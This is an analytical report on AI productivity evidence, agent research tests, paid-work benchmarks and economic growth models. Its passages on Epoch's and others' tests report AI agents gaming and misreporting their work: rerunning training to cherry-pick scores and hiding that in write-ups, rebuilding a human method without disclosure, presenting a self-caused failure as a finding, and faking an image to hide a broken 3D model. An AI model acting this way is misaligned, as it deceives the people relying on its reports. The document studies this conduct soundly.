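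Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken two days by hand. But without AI the researcher would not have made the chart, and it hardly improves the project. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's staff surveys also count such tasks, which would inflate the company's figures. The gain in value is the relevant one for forecasts of takeoff.

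Even the answers about value may be too high. In the 2025 trial, developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as normal when their real speed was 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would lower the survey's range from 1.4–2 to about 0.9–1.3. There's no reason to expect exactly the same error from different people with better tools, but an error that large would remove most of the reported gain.

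METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to review the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

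The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. A constant exaggeration would cancel out when the two estimates are compared, but respondents gave both in the same sitting, so the earlier one depends on memory. It also describes a period in which METR's trial had found a slowdown. METR hopes to repeat the survey with the same people, which would provide better evidence of the trend.

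Records of actual work have a similar bias. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with the agent. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, because they cover only tasks people chose to give the agent.

### From code to a finished product

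Many companies measure their developers' output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

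Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests no human had reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment.

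The number of changes therefore did double, but with less human checking. The steady share of reversals is reassuring, though a company reverses only the changes it notices are faulty. The order to double output may also have inflated the count, since a developer can meet the target by splitting one change into two.

Human review has declined less in public code for AI research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The exception is developers who run fleets of agents. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, down from about half.

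Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan describes their research in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

A simple calculation shows how most of a gain in coding can be lost before a release. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, including 40 hours of writing code. A 180% rise in coding activity multiplies it by 2.8. The last column assumes that reviewing AI-written code takes 20% longer, because He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to being merged into the program.

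| Hours per release | Without AI | Code written 2.8 times as fast | Reviews also 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Writing code | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| Reviewing code | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Testing and releasing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 78 |
| Releases in the same time | 1 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

The division of hours is invented, but it shows that a near-tripling of code and a 30% rise in releases can both be right. Inside AI companies, too, a large speedup in one part of the work can produce a small overall gain. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cites a case in which Google DeepMind's AI sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23%, but reduced total training time by only 1%. That operation must have taken about a twentieth of the training time.

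Some of the extra code is also worth less. METR's *Notes* summarise its finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Released software also needs users, and if twice as many apps compete for the same users, the average app gets half the downloads.

Companies can recover part of the lost gain by automating the next step. In the table, if AI cut reviewing from 24 hours to five, a team could release 1.7 times as much as it did without AI. By the end of the study by He and colleagues, the company had begun to let AI review and approve some changes automatically. Releases and downloads matter much more for economic returns than for takeoff. An AI company can use a better training method without finding customers for it, but it needs researchers, human or AI, who can tell which methods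 are worth trying.

### Agents with a whole research project

In 2026, two groups tested whether agents can do that part of the work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

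The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers had surveyed 12 collaborators beforehand, and most wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the original authors gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped them after small tests on unsuitable data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that failed, then concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Both finished with more than half their AI budget unspent. An AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any of about 15 rounds of revision, and it pointed out many of the same faults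 as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, without rethinking the research.

This suggests AI may be better at recognising poor research than at producing good research. If so, a company could use AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, and progress could be quick. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the evidence is too limited to establish this. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

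*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a way to improve a trained language model. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The agents' models had not seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol would have achieved 35% if its method had not slowed down training.

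Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, in Fable 5's words "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up and Sol left them out, so people had to check everything. Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in their agents, which gave up their more marketable claims when the data contradicted them. Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, which may explain the difference.

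Epoch then tried newer models that had probably been trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding the human method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after some bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the full paper. This weakness differs from the one Kirgis and colleagues found, because these models had access to a good idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had.

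Both tests set a high standard. Epoch chose a human method that had already proven successful, and many capable researchers would also fail to invent one as good with the same resources. The two unpublished papers came from months of work on their questions. Neither test included people working under the same limits, so the results show that agents fell short of good finished research, but not how they compare with a typical researcher given a week.

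The samples are also tiny, with two questions and one method. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. A larger uncertainty is how much of an AI company's progress comes from open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, poor judgement about research questions would matter much less for takeoff.

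### Discoveries that are easy to check

AI has already accelerated some kinds of discovery where results are easy to check. In August, METR compared the number of discoveries in 2026 with the numbers in earlier years, whether or not anyone had credited them to AI. The rise was steepest for security flaws in software. The 2026 figures in the table are partial counts extended to a full year at the same pace.

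| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI is explicitly credited with finding only a small share of the flaws in Firefox and Microsoft products, so its part in those increases is uncertain. One company that tracks flaws counted 45% more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so that gap may close.

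In August, METR found only weak evidence of acceleration in mathematics. AI had helped solve three problems from five well-known lists. The number of new combinatorics papers had doubled between January and July, but paper counts are a poor measure of discovery. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before, and that mathematics papers had no fewer errors.

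Much stronger evidence came in early December. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. It also found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

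This is by far the largest acceleration in the public data, and it consists of finished results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. It shows that faster AI-assisted work can lead to important results. However, a proof doesn't need users or customers, and a computer can often check it, so it avoids most of the steps where software projects lose the gains from faster work.

Easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, nearly all of which have a clear numerical score. The most relevant to AI research is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but METR found only five improvements credited to AI, and they contributed a fairly small share of the speedup. The chess program Stockfish has kept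 improving at its usual rate, with one small speed gain credited to a language model.

One of the seven, the exponent of matrix multiplication, has since fallen sharply. It describes how fast the work grows as the tables of numbers being multiplied get larger. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 and proved that it can go no lower, as Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That drop is about 50 times the total from the previous 16 years. But the exponent concerns extremely large tables, so a lower one doesn't necessarily make AI training cheaper.

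This pattern complicates forecasts of takeoff because an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' model depends on the narrow ability to improve AI algorithms, but the clearest public gains are in security and mathematics. METR suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to find security flaws, or that AI may be less suited to improving algorithms.

Secrecy is another possible reason. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason to keep it secret, whereas publishing a famous proof brings prestige. Companies also restrict their public models. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models. This limit may have contributed to the model's poor result in Epoch's test. If companies use unrestricted versions themselves, public records of algorithmic progress will understate how much AI contributes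 to progress inside those companies.

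## Benchmarks made from paid work

Mathematics and software are only a small part of the work firms pay people to do. To judge whether AI will bring large economic returns, forecasters also need to know how well it prepares price quotes, gives legal advice or designs products. Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from such work. The best scores on them range from under 20% to over 70%, and trends in general capability don't explain the differences well.

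### GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations selected using national statistics. They are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

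Other professionals in the same occupation compare unlabeled work by an AI model and a human expert, and either pick the better one or call it a tie. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% wins or ties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

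A score of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count as successes. If 14% of comparisons ended in a tie, two equally good professionals would each win 43% of the time and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, but the score doesn't measure how bad the other 26% of its work was. A loss over a dull slide counts the same as a loss over a wrong price, even though only the wrong price would lose the firm money.

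APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train AI. The benchmark's 480 tasks cover investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours on average. Professionals wrote the tasks and supplied each with a large set of files, many about other clients or projects. An AI grader checks each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, 30%, in February 2026.

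The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. The projects include animations, product designs and musical arrangements, and took the freelancers 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

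When the RLI appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

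Better test conditions explain part of this rise. In the original tests, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The July tests allowed 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticise the work. Because Fable 5 costs more to run, it had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50.

### Why the scores are so far apart

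The choice of model explains little of the gap. In February, Opus 4.6 had the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and the RLI (4%), and results from an independent version of GDPval suggested it might score above 74% on GDPval itself. The grading standard doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and the RLI either, since both count AI work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's.

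The type of output probably matters more. GDPval tasks mostly call for text, spreadsheets and other office files, which language models handle well. Most RLI projects call for images, video, sound or 3D models, and AI models are much weaker at these. The AI models also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktop that the testers provided.

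Scores also depend on how the tasks were chosen. Mercor used language models to make its tasks harder during review, so a low score partly reflects that selection. It also made models search through irrelevant files, whereas GDPval supplies only what the task needs. Because easier tasks from the same occupations would give the same models higher scores, the percentages can't be read as the share of professional work that AI can do.

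### Whether capability curves predict these scores

METR's time horizon gives a prediction that can be compared with the results. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. If its success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks, it would have these chances on a task of average length from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Average human time | Predicted success | Top score, February 2026 |
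|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | 82% | 30% |
| GDPval | 7 hours | 61% | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | 32% | 4% |

The calculation is rough because it treats every task as average in length and uses a GDPval score from a different model. Still, no single horizon comes close to fitting all three benchmarks. A horizon of 45 minutes would match the scores on APEX-Agents and the RLI but would predict only 13% on GDPval.

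Task length is also a poor predictor of success within the RLI. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was about as likely to succeed on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more likely, so a time horizon fitted to these results would mean very little. In minutes, AI can finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't reliably transcribe music, which may take a skilled person little time.

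The price of a job may be no better as a measure of difficulty for AI. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, scores models by how much money they would have earned. But Brand and Burnham note that RLI freelancers' reported hours correlated well with their pay. If longer projects generally paid more and AI did about as well on them as on shorter ones, then higher-priced projects probably weren't much harder for AI. A model's earnings would then depend on which jobs it happened to be good at.

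The ECI is better at predicting which model will do best. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put models in the same order. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.90 between a benchmark and the ECI, though for one benchmark it was only 0.46. Both medians are inflated because newer models beat much older ones on almost any test, and the 0.90 is also inflated because the ECI uses these benchmarks as inputs. These figures are indirect evidence about paid work, since Epoch mainly compared tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. The RLI results are consistent with the ECI's ranking, with GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Opus 4.6.

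Predicting how models rank is much easier than predicting how much useful work they can do. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a link between ECI points and revenue only as something researchers might hope to find.

A forecaster could instead extend the RLI scores. The best score rose from 2.5% to about 16% in roughly eight months, which is about a sevenfold rise in the odds of success. Another rise of that size in the odds would bring the best score to nearly 60% by spring 2027. If better test conditions accounted for half of the past rise on a logarithmic scale, and can't improve much more, the score would reach only about 34%. Two points are far too few to establish a trend, but even the lower figure would mean that AI could do about a third of these projects to a professional standard.

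### Which jobs the tests cover

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would leave much of the economy untested. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks to the 23 job families in a US government database of occupations. GDPval covered 11 of the families (47.8%), and no other benchmark covered more. All 43 together covered 13 (56.5%).

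This measure can overstate coverage because a single task can be enough to count an area as covered, but the 23 families also include physical jobs that no test of office work could cover. Counting tasks shows the gaps more clearly. Most of the tasks involve computing and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of US workers. Wang and colleagues estimate that management is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but these fields account for only 1.4% and 0.3% of the tasks. The benchmarks also contain little work that involves dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

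*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against aiming for broad coverage, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. The paper's benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate.

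The better approach depends on which economic return a forecaster wants to predict. An AI company can earn a great deal from a few industries that pay well for its best model, so GDPx may be a better guide to revenue. A large rise in national output would require AI to help with much more of the economy, including work for which nobody would buy an expensive model, so gaps in coverage matter more when forecasting output.

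### From a good score to an automated job

Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the RLI to correlate with real usefulness. But they think even near-perfect scores would not show that AI can automate a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. In all three benchmarks, the model receives one set of instructions and hands in one result. An employee usually has to find out what the client wants, ask questions, revise a draft and follow company policies that aren't in the request.

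Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. GDPval excludes tasks that require a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Performance fell when the researchers gave models less context. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

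Epoch AI has tested this more directly by giving models its own employees' work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

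In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Such a report can get most of the steps right and still reach a wrong conclusion, and a reader who trusted it would be worse off than with no report at all.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold may explain why AI's economic effects lag behind its scores. A model that improves from meeting 40% of the requirements to meeting 65% may save some time, but a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. Automation begins only when the work is good enough to use. One task, making a basic chart, had already reached that point. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

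Newer models had not reached the threshold for the remaining tasks by November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest ECI scores. Epoch is one small organisation that mostly does research and writing, so models might reach the threshold earlier or later at other employers. If models are just below the threshold on many tasks, a small gain in capability could automate a lot of work at once.

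### Ho's puzzle

In May 2025, when the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* why AI had not automated far more one-hour tasks. Most emails take much less than an hour to write, and AI can write a plausible one in seconds, but billions of people still write their own. This is now harder to explain, because the best horizons have grown to about a work week, yet in Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

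Part of the answer is that time horizons vary greatly between fields. Ho cites a calculation that AI would have had a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s if researchers had measured it on chess. But this can't be the whole answer for emails, since language models write well.

Ho's examples suggest that missing context is the larger problem. To answer an email about a possible job or a colleague's project, an AI may need to know what the sender and recipient said over lunch, and what the recipient wants. Some context, such as a calendar, is easy to provide. Providing the rest might require recording people's conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems. Better models alone can't supply information that nobody has recorded, although they may ask for it more effectively.

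Many tasks are also hard to separate from the rest of a job. An accountant who reconciles a client's accounts learns which figures to question later. If AI does the reconciling, the accountant has to learn this some other way, so the firm saves less time than the task used to take. Ho similarly argues that large jobs can't always be split into tiny ones. Each piece depends on the others, and when the result is bad it can be hard to tell which piece caused the problem. If splitting always worked, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy.

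### Reliability over several steps

A job with many steps can fail often even if each step is reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and every step has to be right. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

If each step independently succeeded 95% of the time, a 20-step task would succeed about 36% of the time. For even a ten-step task to succeed 95% of the time, the error rate per step would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

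However, failures on different steps are rarely independent. If an AI either understands a ten-step task and gets every step right, or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, a 95% success rate per step gives a 95% chance of completing the whole task. Real tasks usually fall between this case and full independence.

Error correction can help much more than a slightly better model. The table assumes that the AI checks each step, retries the step once if it finds a mistake, and never rejects good work.

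| Errors the check finds | Success rate of second attempt | Success per step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 95% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 95% | 98.8% | 89% |
| 80% | 50% | 97% | 74% |
| All | 95% | 99.75% | 98% |

The fourth row applies when the second attempt tends to fail for the same reason as the first, such as a missing file. Trying again then helps little, however well the AI recognises its mistakes. An unnoticed mistake can also damage every later step.

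There is some evidence that AI agents do better on paid work when their output is checked. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to examine its GDPval files as images before submitting them. The share of agents that did this rose from 15% to 97%, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. For the RLI, the Center for AI Safety added an agent that reviews each piece of work as a demanding client would, because the agents doing the work overrated it. This improved the results, but the Center doesn't say by how much.

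AI is still a poor final judge of these projects. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human judges. It was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model, which requires computer skills that AI agents often lack.

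### The cost of checking

If people have to do the checking, AI may save little time even when it usually succeeds. When a person has to redo every task that the AI gets wrong, AI saves time only if

checking time / time to do the task < AI's success rate

GDPval's graders took more than an hour per comparison, while the tasks took seven hours on average. If checking took one hour and the model succeeded 74% of the time, a person who redid the failed tasks would spend an average of 2.8 hours per task instead of seven. A real client would examine only one piece of work, which is quicker than comparing two, but would have to notice problems without an expert's version to compare it with. Checking isn't fully reliable either, since GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

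For short tasks, checking the AI's work can use up most of the time it saves. If an email takes four minutes to write, and reading the AI's draft and comparing it with earlier messages takes three, the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to save any time on average. This helps explain Ho's puzzle, because a task's length affects how much time AI can save as well as how hard the task is.

The price of running AI can also matter when most attempts fail. On the RLI, a client who spent the full $150 cap on each attempt by Fable 5 would pay about $950 in AI costs for each acceptable project, while the average project was worth $600. At a 50% success rate, the client would pay $300. These figures are upper limits, since many attempts cost less than the cap and a client could use AI only for the kinds of project it does well. But they show how a higher success rate alone could take AI from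 costing more than a freelancer to costing half as much.

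## Economic models of how capability becomes output

When AI makes a piece of work cheaper, the effect on the economy depends first on how much the economy was spending on that work. Economists add up these savings in several ways, and their estimates range from less than 1% extra productivity over a decade to growth without limit, mostly because they make different assumptions about the work that AI can't do.

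### Adding up cheaper tasks

The simplest method, task accounting, multiplies the share of costs that AI affects by the saving on those costs. If AI halves the cost of tasks that make up 10% of the economy's costs, the economy saves about 5%. This saving happens only once, so if the change takes five years, growth is about one percentage point a year higher during that time and then returns to its old rate.

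The method rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper of the Anthropic Institute, apply it to AI as follows:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of costs × share of labour's tasks affected × share of that work done with AI × saving

Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. In their middle scenario for 2030, labour makes up 60% of costs, AI affects 30% of labour's tasks, and people or firms use it for 40% of the work on those tasks. It lowers the logarithm of the cost by 0.45, which is a saving of 36%. The gain is

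0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3%

The rule works only for small changes because it holds cost shares fixed, while the real shares change as tasks get cheaper. In the first example, halving the cost of the affected tasks brings it to 5 out of a total of 95, so a second halving saves only 2.6% if the economy buys the same amount of everything. Applying the original share to ten halvings would give a saving of 50%, although the tasks made up only 10% of costs to begin with.

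Estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth depend heavily on their inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI might add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. He assumed that AI would affect tasks worth about 5% of the economy within ten years and make them about 15% cheaper, for a total gain of about 0.75% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these assumptions and calculated 0.7 points a year.

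Korinek and colleagues vary the inputs across three scenarios but do not say how likely each one is. The productivity column comes from the simple rule, and the GDP column comes from their full model.

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks affected | Share done with AI | Saving | Productivity gain | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 3.2% | 8.3% |
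| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 14% | 32% |

Each input in the extreme scenario is at most about three times its value in the modest one, but together they make the productivity gain 20 times as large. People who disagree moderately about each input can therefore reach very different estimates of the gain.

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms buy more machines to do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, the economy ends up with about 14% more capital, which adds more than five points to GDP, compared with about three from cheaper tasks. If chips, power or money for new data centres were hard to get, the gain in GDP would be much smaller.

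All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected about 14% of labour's tasks and did about 10% of the work on them. It therefore did about 1.4% of labour's work, which by the simple rule would have raised productivity by 0.3% to 0.4%. An effect that small is easy to miss in national statistics, so failing to find it there would not favour the modest scenario over the others.

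The 10% is partly a judgement, because surveys of AI adoption disagree widely. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues cite a representative US Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of firms used AI, and a McKinsey survey, skewed heavily towards large corporations, in which 88% did. Even the lower figure overstates how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user if it applies AI to only a few tasks.

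### Tasks that depend on each other

Work that AI can't do limits an economy just as it limits a researcher's speed. If a fixed sequence of steps takes ten hours and AI makes nine of those hours instant, the work goes only ten times as fast. If AI also made nine tenths of the last hour instant, the work would go 100 times as fast. The limit would disappear if AI took over everything.

Economists use an elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how much tasks depend on each other, the same kind of elasticity that Whitfill and Wu estimated for labour and computing power. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit how much the others can add to output.

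In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the scarce tasks "weak links" and argues that they will delay the large gains from AI. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, the internal combustion engine and the internet spread.

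Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if some tasks became unlimited and free. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, then

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| σ | Gain from free software (2% of GDP) | Gain from free cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and put the resulting gain from cognitive work at 18%. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. This uncertainty seriously weakens any precise forecast, because the result varies more than tenfold across the plausible values of σ.

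The gains in the table are also small because the formula assumes that the people and machines freed by AI don't move to the remaining tasks. The ten-hour example assumes they do, since the work speeds up tenfold only if people spend all their time on the last step. If a third of the economy's workers and machines were freed and could do the remaining work as well as those already doing it, the output of that work would rise by half. At a σ of 0.3, total output would then rise by 78% instead of 19%.

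Many people would find that move hard. Korinek and colleagues report that among unemployed Americans from cognitive occupations who found work in 2010–19, only 19% took a job outside those occupations. The 19% gain is therefore closer to what would happen soon after a sudden change, and the 78% gain is closer to what might happen once people had retrained.

### Jones's slow transition

Jones and Tonetti also model how automation spreads over decades. They estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from machines taking over more tasks. If machines had kept improving but done only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

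Jones and Tonetti then use their model to project growth under two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern seen in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, down from 19% in the January version of the paper. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

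The two versions differ in how fast the set of tasks that need people shrinks at the start, which is 1.7% a year in the first and 4% in the second. At those rates the set would halve in 41 years or 17. In the version where this set shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth eventually explodes if, roughly,

0.5% + 1.43 × (yearly rate of automation) > 3%

The threshold is an automation rate of about 1.75% a year, barely above the historical rate of 1.7%. The cautious forecast therefore depends on acceleration being very slow near the threshold, not on the economy being far from an explosion.

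The historical rate of automation is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated them over the decades, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the advantage of machines in private business could be as small as 0.1 percentage points instead of 3.6.

A different objection is that the history of automation is the wrong guide. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because AI may be general enough to automate tasks much sooner than history suggests. Earlier machines mostly did a narrow range of work, so people had to invent a new one for each remaining task. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Evidence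 about AI's generality is therefore more relevant than its best scores, and results on paid work are still very uneven.

### Full automation

In these models, automating everything has a much larger effect than automating almost everything. If people must always do 5% of tasks, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output when the other 95% become free. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

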